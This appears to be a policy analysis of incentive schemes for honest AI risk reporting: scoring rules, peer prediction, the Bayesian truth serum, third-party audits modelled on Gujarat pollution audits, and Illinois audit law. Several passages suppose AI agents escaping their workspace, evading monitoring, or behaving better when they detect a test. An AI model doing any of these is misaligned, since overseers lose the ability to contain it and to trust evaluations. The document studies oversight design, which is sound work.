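For example, suppose the regulator tightens its precautions gradually as the reported risk rises, so that a report of *f* reduces the chance of an accident to 0.3 − 0.5*f*. The honest report is 20%, since 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. Under the Brier score, though, the developer's best report is 27.5%, which lowers the true chance to about 16% and the developer's expected penalty from 0.160W to 0.149W. The developer gains by overstating the risk by 11 percentage points because the extra precautions make the outcome more predictable.

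Every strictly proper rule can fail in this way, even when there is only one honest forecast. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the forecasts with the best Brier scores were off by an average distance of 0.10.

If there are only two outcomes and a known limit on how steeply the forecast affects them, a suitable rule can make the error as small as the regulator likes. But the stakes become extremely uneven. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an expert is paid millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. The result also doesn't cover a pause triggered at exactly 20%, because the chance of an accident changes abruptly at that threshold. For three or more outcomes, such as no accident, a minor one and a catastrophe, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can remove the error.

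Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for using their forecasts to manipulate events. In Chan's model, which includes audits, a simple class of scoring rules avoids this problem.

### Separate forecasts for running and pausing

The regulator could instead ask how likely an accident is if the system runs and how likely one is if it doesn't. These questions do have honest answers, 30% and 1%, but the regulator can check only one of them against what happens, because the system will either run or not.

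Hanson proposed *decision markets* for choices of this kind. Participants forecast the result of each option, the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast, and forecasts about the other options are void. Othman and Sandholm showed that these markets do not reward accuracy the way ordinary prediction markets do.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market rewards improvements on the previous forecast. If the expert corrects only the solar figure, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and the expert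 expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar figure.

A developer could use the same loophole. If its warning leads to a pause, nobody tests its estimate of what would have happened without the pause, so the score cannot distinguish an honest 30% from an invented 90%.

Chen and colleagues show that strictly proper incentives require the decision maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance. Suppose the regulator lets a random 5% of the systems with reported risks above 20% run, and multiplies their scores by 20. Since 0.05 × 20 = 1, the expected penalty for an inaccurate risk estimate is the same as if every system had run, so the developer can no longer escape the score by influencing the decision. The chance of the worse action can be very small. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact rule, as long as they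 trust that every action has some chance.

When the danger is grave, even a small chance of letting the system run is hard to accept. If an accident would cost the public $1 billion and the risk is 30%, letting 5% of such systems run costs an average of $15 million for each system reported. Reducing the share to 0.1% lowers that to $300,000, but the regulator then has to multiply the score by 1,000. With W at $100 million, a developer that honestly warned of a 30% risk and then had the accident would owe $49 billion. Officials would also have to release a system just after learning that it was dangerous. If developers expect them to refuse, the incentive to report honestly disappears. Randomly pausing a few safe systems would be easier to defend, but it would only test forecasts of what happens during a pause.

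Uncertainty about other people's forecasts can sometimes replace the lottery. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), participants report at the same time without seeing each other's answers, so none of them knows what the decision will be. But a developer does know if its own reported probability determines whether it must pause.

A lottery doesn't remove the developer's interest in avoiding the pause either. Chen and colleagues assume that the experts don't care which action the decision maker takes. Boutilier assumes that experts do care, but that the decision doesn't affect the event they forecast. A developer cares about the decision and forecasts an event that the decision affects, so neither solution is enough by itself.

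Chen and colleagues also consider asking an expert for a recommendation instead of probabilities, which requires no lottery. A regulator could adapt this by charging the developer for an accident and letting it recommend whether to pause. Suppose the charge is $200 million, the pause costs $40 million and a paused system is safe. The developer recommends a pause when it believes the probability of an accident is above 20%, because the expected charge then exceeds the cost of the pause. This gives the right decision for every belief, including 20.1%, with a charge of only five times the cost of the pause. However, the regulator learns only whether the belief is above 20%, and the charge deters only developers that could afford to pay it.

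### Accidents too rare to score

Developers of 100 independent systems might each report a 0.1% chance of an accident. If they are right, the chance that no system has an accident is about 90%. If the true chance is 1% each, it is still about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). A record without accidents is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure.

If each system has a 1% risk of an accident, the chance of no accidents falls to 5% after about 300 systems, which would take 30 years at ten systems a year. The systems also may not be independent. If they all share the same flaw and would fail together, the chance of no accidents is still 99%.

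The financial incentive is also weak. Suppose the largest possible fine is about $100 million. Under the Brier score, a developer that believes the risk of an accident is 1% but reports 0.1% loses only about $8,100 on average. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, does better for rare events. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the developer would owe $100 million for an accident after reporting 0.1%, the same lie costs it about $204,000 on average, still far less than a $40 million pause. The regulator would also have to set a minimum report, because a developer that reported zero and had an accident would owe an infinite amount.

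The regulator could ask about more frequent events that it will observe whatever it decides. For instance, the developer could forecast how often its agent will escape its workspace in 1,000 test runs at an outside laboratory. If the developer believes the rate is 3% but reports 1%, it predicts 10 escapes while expecting about 30. The test can run even if the regulator pauses public use, and the result arrives within weeks. Someone still has to judge what the escapes imply about serious accidents, and the developer can still misreport that judgement. A regulator that cannot wait for accidents could also score a warning against other people's reports.

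### Staking money on test results

In the model from *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, a provider chooses a licence instead of reporting a probability. It pays a fee to enter the market, and the licence determines how much it may earn, depending on test results. The regulator wants every provider that meets its standard to expect a profit, and every other provider to expect to earn no more than the fee.

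Suppose the standard is a failure rate below 10%. The fee is $9 million, and the licence lets the provider earn $10 million if its system passes one randomly chosen test and nothing if it fails. A provider with a 5% failure rate expects to earn $9.5 million before the fee, so it enters. One with a 20% failure rate expects to earn only $8 million, so it stays out. Providers just above or below the standard also make the right choice, although entering would gain or lose them very little.

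*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* proves that a set of licences can separate the two groups exactly only if the set of failing providers is closed and convex. Convexity means that a random mixture of two failing systems must also fail. Checklists often break this condition, for example when they require a failure rate below 10% in hacking tests and below 10% in biology tests.

| System | Hacking failures | Biology failures | Meets the standard? |
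|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16% | 2% | No |
| B | 2% | 16% | No |
| Half of requests to A, half to B | 9% | 9% | Yes |

If each test run can reveal one type of failure, a provider's expected earnings from the mixture are the average of its expected earnings from A and B. A licence that keeps both A and B out of the market therefore also keeps out the mixture, even though the mixture meets the standard. A limit on the combined failure rate, such as 15%, would avoid this problem, because A, B and the mixture all have a combined rate of 18%, so all three would exceed it.

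The result applies to a developer's warning only if tests can measure the danger. It also assumes that providers know how their systems will perform and care about average profit. The tests must represent actual use, so a system that behaves better when it detects a test could defeat the scheme.

Rare accidents again require very large stakes. To admit only developers with an accident risk below 1%, the regulator could charge a fee of $990 million and let a developer earn $1 billion if a year passes without an accident. A developer with a 2% risk would expect to lose $10 million and stay out. If launching would also attract investment worth $40 million to its owners, the developer would enter anyway, unless the regulator knew about that benefit and raised the fee by the same amount.

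## Checking one developer's report against another's

A regulator that cannot wait for an accident to test a developer's report can compare it with rivals' reports. Suppose two developers train their agents with the same method, which may have a flaw that leads agents to evade monitoring. Each developer's tests of its own agents then give it some evidence about the other's. *Peer prediction* pays a developer according to how well its report predicts another developer's report. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction mainly for reviews of products, papers and proposals, where there may be no independent fact to check a review against.

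### A reward for matching

Suppose the flaw exists with probability 0.5, and each developer's tests are right 80% of the time. The two sets of tests make their errors independently. A developer whose tests indicate danger puts the chance of the flaw at 80%, so it expects the other's tests to agree with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The regulator pays each developer *R* if their reports match. If the other developer is honest, admitting danger earns 0.68R on average and claiming safety earns 0.32R. If an admission costs *K*, the developer tells the truth only if

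0.68R − K ≥ 0.32R, or K ≤ 0.36R.

If a pause costs $40 million, *R* must be at least $111 million. A developer whose tests indicate safety has no reason to lie, because "safe" is more likely to match the other developer's report and brings no pause. So honest reporting by both developers is an equilibrium, but not the only one. The table shows each developer's average earnings, after any pause costs, if *R* is $120 million.

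| What both developers do | Chance of a match | Average payoff ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 62 |
| Always report "danger" | 100% | 80 |
| Always report "safe" | 100% | 120 |

Neither developer gains by departing alone from any of these. When both always report "safe", they collect the reward for certain and avoid the pause, while the regulator pays $240 million and learns nothing from the reports. A larger reward doesn't help, because the advantage of always reporting "safe" over honesty is 0.32R + 0.5K, which grows with *R*.

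Peer prediction also works only for dangers that more than one developer can detect. If an agent escapes on one developer's servers because of a local configuration error, the other developer's tests can't detect it. The chance of a match is then the same whether or not the escape happened, so the reward gives the first developer no reason to admit it.

### Rare flaws

Rewarding developers for matching reports can penalize honesty even when nobody colludes. Suppose the flaw exists with probability 0.1. After a danger signal, a developer puts the chance of the flaw at 31% and the chance that the other developer also sees danger at 38%. Reporting "safe" is therefore more likely to produce a match, so the reward would encourage the developer to lie even without a pause.

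Miller and colleagues solve this by treating each report as a forecast of the other developer's report. The regulator converts a "danger" report into a 38% probability that the other developer will report danger, and a "safe" report into a 22% probability. It then scores that probability against the other developer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. If the other developer is honest, a developer that has seen danger agrees with the 38% forecast, so it expects its best score from reporting danger.

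The incentive to report honestly is weak because the two forecasts are close together. With a Brier penalty multiplied by *W* dollars, a false "safe" adds only (0.385 − 0.216)² × *W*, or about 0.028*W*, to the expected penalty. *W* has to be about $1.4 billion for this to outweigh a $40 million pause. At that size, the developers could cut their average penalty from $264 million to $66 million by agreeing to always report "safe".

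Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each participant's comparison partner at random after the reports are in, checking the reports for suspicious patterns, and sometimes hiring an outside expert. With at least three participants, the scheme can also fund every payment from the participants, so they cannot all increase their payments by colluding. But colluding would still let developers avoid their pauses. And if the whole industry has agreed to report "safe", it doesn't matter which partner the regulator picks.

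### Making the truth pay better than an agreed lie

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a result by Jurca and Faltings that, with one yes-or-no question and two participants, every scheme of this kind that makes truth an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Later designs mostly avoid this problem by asking several questions. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a scheme that pays participants when their answers to the same question match and charges them when their answers to different questions match.

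Suppose the regulator asks both developers about three possible flaws, each with the 50% prior and 80% accuracy used above. It secretly picks one question for the reward and pays each developer *R* if their answers to it match. It then compares the first developer's answer to a second question with the other developer's answer to the third, and deducts *R* from each if those match. Honest developers match 68% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so each earns 0.18*R* on average. Developers that always report "safe" match every time, so the deduction cancels the reward and they earn nothing.

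Honesty becomes more expensive, because an admission on any of the three questions can bring a pause but only one question earns the reward. The condition tightens from K ≤ 0.36R to K ≤ 0.12R, so if the pause for each admission costs $40 million, *R* has to be at least $333 million.

Developers can tell a question about hacking from one about biology, so they can coordinate their answers question by question, which the design assumes they cannot do. They might agree to report danger on the first question and safety on the other two, whatever their tests show. Their answers would then always match on the same question but match on different questions only a third of the time, earning them 0.67R each. That is almost four times what they would earn by reporting truthfully, and they would have to admit only one danger, which might not be real.

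Severity grades cause another difficulty. On a five-grade form, a developer that sees grade 2 expects the other to report grade 1 or 3 more often than usual. Both can then earn more by reporting 1 whenever they see 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues checked whether real grading data met the condition that rules this out, using 325,523 assessments that students on online courses had made of each other's work. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none with more. Their own scheme, Correlated Agreement, rewards pairs of answers that occur together more often than they would by chance. The designer has to know which pairs those are or estimate them from a large number of reports, and there will hopefully never be enough serious AI incidents to do that.

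Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that honest, careful reporting becomes essentially the only equilibrium if there is any chance that a trusted participant answers each question truthfully. But they assume that participants care only about payments and effort. If the other developer always reports "safe" and there is a 5% chance that the regulator compares against a trusted tester instead, the reward has to be 20 times as large, or about $6.7 billion, to outweigh the pause.

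None of these schemes is strategy-proof for a developer facing a pause. Suppose all its rivals report "safe" whatever they know. The developer's test result then doesn't change what it expects to earn from either answer, so the earlier proof about unchecked reports applies, and a strategy-proof scheme must leave it equally well off either way. The regulator would have to pay exactly *K* for an admission, and any extra reward for matching the rivals' reports would make lying more profitable. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) comes closest, with a scheme in which no strategy has a higher expected payment than telling the truth, whatever the others do. But when rivals' reports carry no information, lying can earn as much as the truth, so even a small *K* makes lying the better choice.

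### The Bayesian truth serum

The schemes so far require the regulator to know how likely the flaw is, or at least how developers' signals are related. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gets this information from the respondents. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. If *k* is the respondent's answer, the score is

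ln(aₖ / eₖ) + α Σⱼ aⱼ ln(fⱼ / aⱼ).

Here *a* is the actual share of respondents giving a particular answer, *e* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *f* is the respondent's own prediction. The first term is high when an answer is more common than people predicted. The second term, with a positive weight α, penalises inaccurate predictions.

People who have seen danger expect danger signals to be more common than others do. They therefore expect the group to underestimate how many people will answer "danger", even if they think they are in the minority. The table shows the first term for the rare flaw, which has a 10% prior, when a very large number of people answer honestly.

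| | Answer "danger" | Answer "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the flaw exists | 0.85 | −1.17 |
| Score if it does not | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| Expected score after a danger signal | 0.13 | −0.31 |

Telling the truth earns 0.44 points more than lying, even though the respondent expects only 38% of the others to agree. If each point were worth $91 million, that gain would just outweigh the cost of a $40 million pause.

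### Using the serum to price AI risk

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the American government insure AI developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Developers training models above a computing threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. To set the fee, the government would estimate the cost of various disasters and survey experts, including the developers, about their probability. It would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method designed to reward honest answers.

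Unlike scoring forecasts against events, this would let the government pay respondents soon after the survey, without waiting for a disaster they might not survive. Developers could also reveal what their private information implies about risk without handing over the details. But the serum is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are few developers, their information may overlap heavily, and they pay the fee.

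Prelec's method relies on a large group. If only six developers answered, each one's choice would move the shares by 17 percentage points. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes variants for as few as two or three people, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that in one of them, blind agreement earns the highest possible reward. Trout would instead make independent experts the vast majority of respondents. That makes it more plausible that the group is honest, but the experts can outweigh the people with the best information. If 45 outsiders put the risk at 1% and five developers that have seen worrying test results put it at 10%, the average is 1.9%.

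Correlation helps only up to a point. If everyone relies on the same published benchmark, respondents will predict each other's answers almost perfectly, and their scores for those answers will be close to zero. A developer that is the only one to know of a flaw has the opposite problem, because its discovery doesn't change what it expects others to say. In both cases the serum gives developers little reason to be honest. Trout would bar participants from surveying experts shortly beforehand, since they could use the results to predict answers. Published surveys would have the same effect, and Trout himself cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers.

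The conflict of interest is easier to measure. Suppose the fee is the average estimate times $100 billion of damage, and there are 50 respondents. A developer that answers 1% instead of 5% lowers the average by 0.08 percentage points and its own fee by $80 million. If honesty is worth 0.44 points, as in the example, the serum would have to pay about $182 million per point to offset this. Trout accepts that the payout might need to be much larger, but also suggests leaving a developer's own estimate out of its fee. The developer then no longer saves money by understating the risk, but its answer still affects its competitors' fees, so it has a reason to exaggerate. The government also has to set each developer's fee without that developer's own estimate, which is probably the best informed.

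### Cheap truth at high stakes

Miller and colleagues credit Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean, among others, with the insight that people can be induced to report private information honestly when that information is correlated. Crémer and McLean's 1988 paper on auctions shows that a seller can use this correlation to extract the bidders' entire surplus. The seller attaches a bet to each bidder's report that is fair if the report is true but carries a large expected loss if it is false.

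Return to the two developers with a 50% prior and 80% accuracy. The regulator attaches no bet to a "danger" report. A developer that reports "safe" pays $75.6 million if the other reports danger and receives $35.6 million if the other also reports safety. An honest one expects the other to report danger 32% of the time, so it breaks even:

0.32 × (−75.6) + 0.68 × 35.6 ≈ 0.

A developer that hides a danger signal expects the other developer to report danger 68% of the time, so it loses an average of $40 million, exactly what the pause would have cost. Slightly larger bets make honesty strictly better. The bets cost the regulator nothing on average, whereas the matching reward of $120 million would cost it an average of $82 million for each honest developer.

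The bets grow quickly as the developers' tests become less accurate, because honest and lying developers then have similar beliefs about what the other developer will report.

| Accuracy of each developer's tests | Loss if the other reports danger | Gain if the other reports safety |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $51 million | $11 million |
| 80% | $76 million | $36 million |
| 60% | $520 million | $480 million |
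| 51% | $50 billion | $50 billion |

Few developers could afford to lose a $50 billion bet, and even a $520 million one might bankrupt a small company that had told the truth. The regulator also has to know the correlation. If it assumes the tests are 80% accurate but they are right only 70% of the time, an honest "safe" report loses $11 million on average. A false one loses $29 million, which is less than the $40 million cost of a pause, so developers hide danger.

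Two developers can turn the bets into a subsidy by agreeing to always report "safe", whatever their tests show. They gain more from this agreement when their tests are less accurate. Each wins $36 million when the tests are 80% accurate and $480 million when they are 60% accurate.

### Experiments with peer prediction

In an online experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014), participants received private yes-or-no signals and repeatedly earned peer-prediction payments for reporting them. The researchers showed them what each combination of reports would pay. According to Lehmann, participants quickly coordinated on untruthful reports that paid better, while people on a flat payment were more honest. The game made collusion unusually easy, and honesty required no effort, but frontier developers also deal with each other repeatedly and can work out what a payment formula rewards. Shnayder and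 colleagues mention another experiment in which uninformative reporting wasn't a problem, possibly because participants had many possible answers, which made it harder to coordinate.

The truth serum looks more successful in two studies of donations, by Weaver and Prelec (2013) and by Barrage and Lee (2010). Both compared real decisions with hypothetical ones, in which people tend to be more generous.

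| Study | Real donations | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with the serum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec: share of earnings given | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee: share voting to give | 40% | 81% | 66% |

However, the researchers did not explain the formula to participants and only told them that honesty would maximise their reward. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that such studies test people's trust in the claim, not the serum. In Barrage and Lee's study, the serum worked only on women and inexperienced participants. A developer's lawyers and economists would read the formula rather than rely on the claim.

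Two other lines of research are closer to incident reports and early warnings. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tested *peer betting*, in which participants bet on what others will report. It increased admissions of breaking infectious-disease safety guidance by 10%, though participants also said they understood the survey less well. A study of a very similar method found no effect. Karger and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people to make forecasts and paid some of them for predicting the forecasts of a skilled team. The forecasts of this paid group were significantly more accurate than those of people without an accuracy reward, and not significantly worse than those of people scored against real outcomes. But unlike a developer facing a $40 million pause, these forecasters had no large loss to avoid by misreporting. After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concludes that the evidence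 doesn't yet justify using them in science, policy or business, and that none fully resists collusion.

### What developers already share

Some frontier developers exchange safety information without any such payments. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies in the pilot. They share information about vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to gain access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes.

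A member benefits from learning about a weakness before attackers exploit it in that member's models. The Forum describes no payment for accuracy and no penalty for withholding or misstating information, so a company might take in more information than it shares. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to share only with contributors would address this problem. Members also have more reason to share a new way of attacking models, which threatens them all, than to admit that one of their own agents escaped.

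The Forum says that sharing in the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. Outsiders can't easily check this. The Future of Life Institute assessed AI companies' incident reporting and information sharing in late 2025 and said the details of how the agreement is implemented and used were unclear. It found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared such information with other companies.

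The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing triggers a duty to report to regulators. Sharing works because *K* is small, and it would stop working if the regulator ordered pauses based on what members told each other. Sharing also makes it harder to check one developer's report against another's. Once a developer has told the others about a flaw, their reports may just repeat its findings, and developers who discuss flaws with each other can also agree on what to tell the regulator. A regulator could require each developer to file its own report before discussing the flaw with the others, but the others' systems would stay exposed in the meantime.

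## Auditors and employees as independent sources

Comparing developers' reports can't expose an incident that only one developer could have seen. An auditor with access to that developer's logs might still reveal it, as might an employee who has read them. Either would raise *p*, the chance that the authorities find a concealed incident. If the regulator's own checks find it with probability 0.2 and a second source independently reveals it with probability *a*, then

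p = 1 − 0.8(1 − a).

Suppose a developer caught hiding an incident faces a $100 million sanction, reporting carries no fine, and the regulator imposes a pause that costs $40 million whenever it learns of an incident. The developer then reports once *p*, the probability that a hidden incident is discovered, reaches about 29%. The regulator's inspectors alone bring *p* to 20%, so a second, independent source has to reveal only about 11% of concealed incidents. If the auditor and the inspectors read the same edited logs, they will miss the same incidents and *p* will stay at 20%. Auditors and employees also usually get their income from the developer, which gives them a reason to keep quiet.

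### Why an auditor might keep quiet

Suppose an auditor finds an incident that the developer has hidden. The auditor makes $2 million a year in profit from this client and expects ten more years of work if its report is favourable, so telling the truth would cost it about $20 million. If a second team exposed a false report, the auditor would lose its licence, worth $50 million. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $10 million. Even without a bribe, the auditor can therefore expect to gain $10 million by keeping quiet.

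If the regulator instead assigns auditors at random and pays them a flat fee, an auditor no longer loses business by telling the truth. The developer could still bribe it, though. An honest finding costs the developer the $100 million sanction and the $40 million pause. If the auditor lies and a second team exposes the incident with probability *v*, the developer expects to lose only 140*v*, so it would pay up to 140(1 − v) for the lie. An auditor that would lose *A* if exposed would want at least *vA*. No bribe can satisfy both if

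vA > 140(1 − v).

*A* has to exceed $560 million at v = 0.2 and $140 million at v = 0.5. Few auditing firms have that much to lose, so the regulator would probably also need criminal penalties for bribery.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested reforms of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

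The rules already barred an audit firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

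- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

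Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced backchecks at factories under the old system. The first two rows of the table show the share of readings for particulates, a type of air pollution, that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. The last row covers all pollutants and shows how much more often auditors reported a reading within the limit than the backchecks did.

| | Old system | New system |
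|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings reported as within the limit | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors moving to the new system.

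About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was also lower at factories under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's focus on the worst violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the average effect is uncertain, since capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

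The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors. In a typical year, about three in ten factories in each group filed no audit. Some were exempt or had closed, but others chose to risk a penalty.

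### Where AI audits differ

The backchecks worked because two honest teams using the same method at the same chimney should get similar readings. A second team can likewise repeat a count of an agent's unauthorised connections exactly, if the developer has preserved the log. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether an event "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Suppose an auditor gets a $1 million bonus if a second team agrees with its report. If the audit is a simple count, an honest auditor might match the second team 95% of the time and a dishonest one 5%, so honesty raises the expected bonus by $900,000. If the audit requires judgement, the rates might be 60% and 40%, and honesty raises it by only $200,000. An auditor that reported a danger most experts would miss would probably lose the bonus. Peer prediction has the same weakness when only one party can see a danger.

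Random assignment is also harder for AI audits. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms for several hundred factories in its first year, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. An AI auditor may need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for such complex audits, but this would give the auditor more time to become friendly with the client.

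Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. A developer could similarly watch its agents more closely during an audit. It would be harder to prepare for an audit of last year's logs, provided the developer could not edit them.

### Who would audit AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. Auditors would interview staff and see internal records, such as documentation of training processes and minutes of safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues say that such access now usually depends on individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

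They describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. They say the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. An audit at the first level could confirm that a developer has a sensible reporting procedure but miss an incident that staff had removed from the records.

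To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and so may benefit from more demand for audits. Brundage and colleagues also propose that a separate body inspect the auditors, which would help guard against this conflict of interest.

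Illinois will be the first American state to require such audits. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That rules out shareholdings, but an auditor may also lie to keep a client, as the one in the example above did without owning any shares.

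Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. DLA Piper (2026), quoting the law, says the audit covers compliance with the section on developers' safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the developer's obligations under the Act generally. If the narrower reading is right, an auditor could do everything the law requires without checking whether the developer had reported its incidents.

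The table compares the Illinois rules with those in Gujarat. It includes employees, who can see more than most auditors but depend on the developer for their jobs.

| Source | Who selects it | Who pays it | What it can see | Who receives the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat auditor, old system | Factory | Factory | Pollution on three visits a year | Factory and regulator |
| Gujarat auditor, new system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Pollution on three visits a year | Factory and regulator |
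| Illinois auditor from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Developer, with a summary for the public |
| Employee in Illinois | Developer | Developer | Whatever the job gives access to | Company's directors, or the Attorney General |

The Illinois system resembles Gujarat's old one in how auditors are chosen and paid. The legislature could copy Gujarat's reform by having the state assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a levy on developers. It could also have a second team repeat part of each audit.

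The public summary is unlikely to reveal a hidden incident. Crowell & Moring call it "high-level", and the developer publishes it on its own website within 30 days of receiving the report. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to company boards and executives, but to regulators only in some cases. The auditor should report hidden incidents directly to the regulator, because the executives may have decided to hide them. But developers would be more careful about what they showed an auditor with that duty.

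### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026).

An embedded evaluator could notice an incident within days, while an annual auditor might read about it a year later. But a company that has invited evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Suppose an evaluator would see 30% of the incidents the developer wants to hide, well above the 11% needed in the first example. If the evaluator needs the company's permission to tell anyone about those incidents, the company will refuse, and *a* falls to zero. The pledges will therefore do little to deter concealment unless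 evaluators can report to the regulator without permission and the company cannot dismiss them for it.

There are few experts, and they often change jobs. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives incident reports. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to be lenient, even if someone else pays them now. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI models.

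### Amnesty for employees who confess

*Self-Reporting Schemes and Corporate Crime* (Angelucci and Han, 2015) models an employee who can do something that benefits him but harms his employer and the public, such as skipping slow safety checks. The employer can discourage this by paying a bonus if there is no accident, or tolerate it because prevention is too expensive. When an accident happens, the authority audits some of the companies involved and punishes both employer and employee if it finds proof. The employee can also confess before any accident.

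If neither side minds risk, the best policy is to let the confessing employee off completely and reduce the company's sanction only partly. Let *s* be the employee's sanction without a confession, *S* the company's, and *p* the chance that the authority convicts them if they stay silent. After a confession, the company pays

p(s + S).

Suppose s is $100,000, S is $100 million and p is 0.2. The company then pays $20.02 million if its employee confesses. To keep him quiet, it would have to compensate him for the expected sanction of $20,000 that he could avoid by confessing. Added to the company's own expected sanction of $20 million, this brings the cost of silence to $20.02 million as well. Before the amnesty, the company expected to pay only $20 million for tolerating the act. Because tolerating misconduct now costs more, more employers prevent it, even though the authority does no additional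 audits.

Amnesty may encourage misconduct, since an employee can skip the checks and then confess without penalty. A bonus for avoiding an accident limits this effect. Suppose skipping the checks is worth $200,000 to the employee and raises the chance of an accident from 20% to 80%. A $334,000 bonus is then just enough to deter him.

| What the employee does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Follows the rules | 0.8 × 300,000 = $240,000 |
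| Skips the checks and stays silent | 200,000 + 0.2 × 300,000 − 20,000 = $240,000 |
| Skips the checks and confesses | $200,000 |

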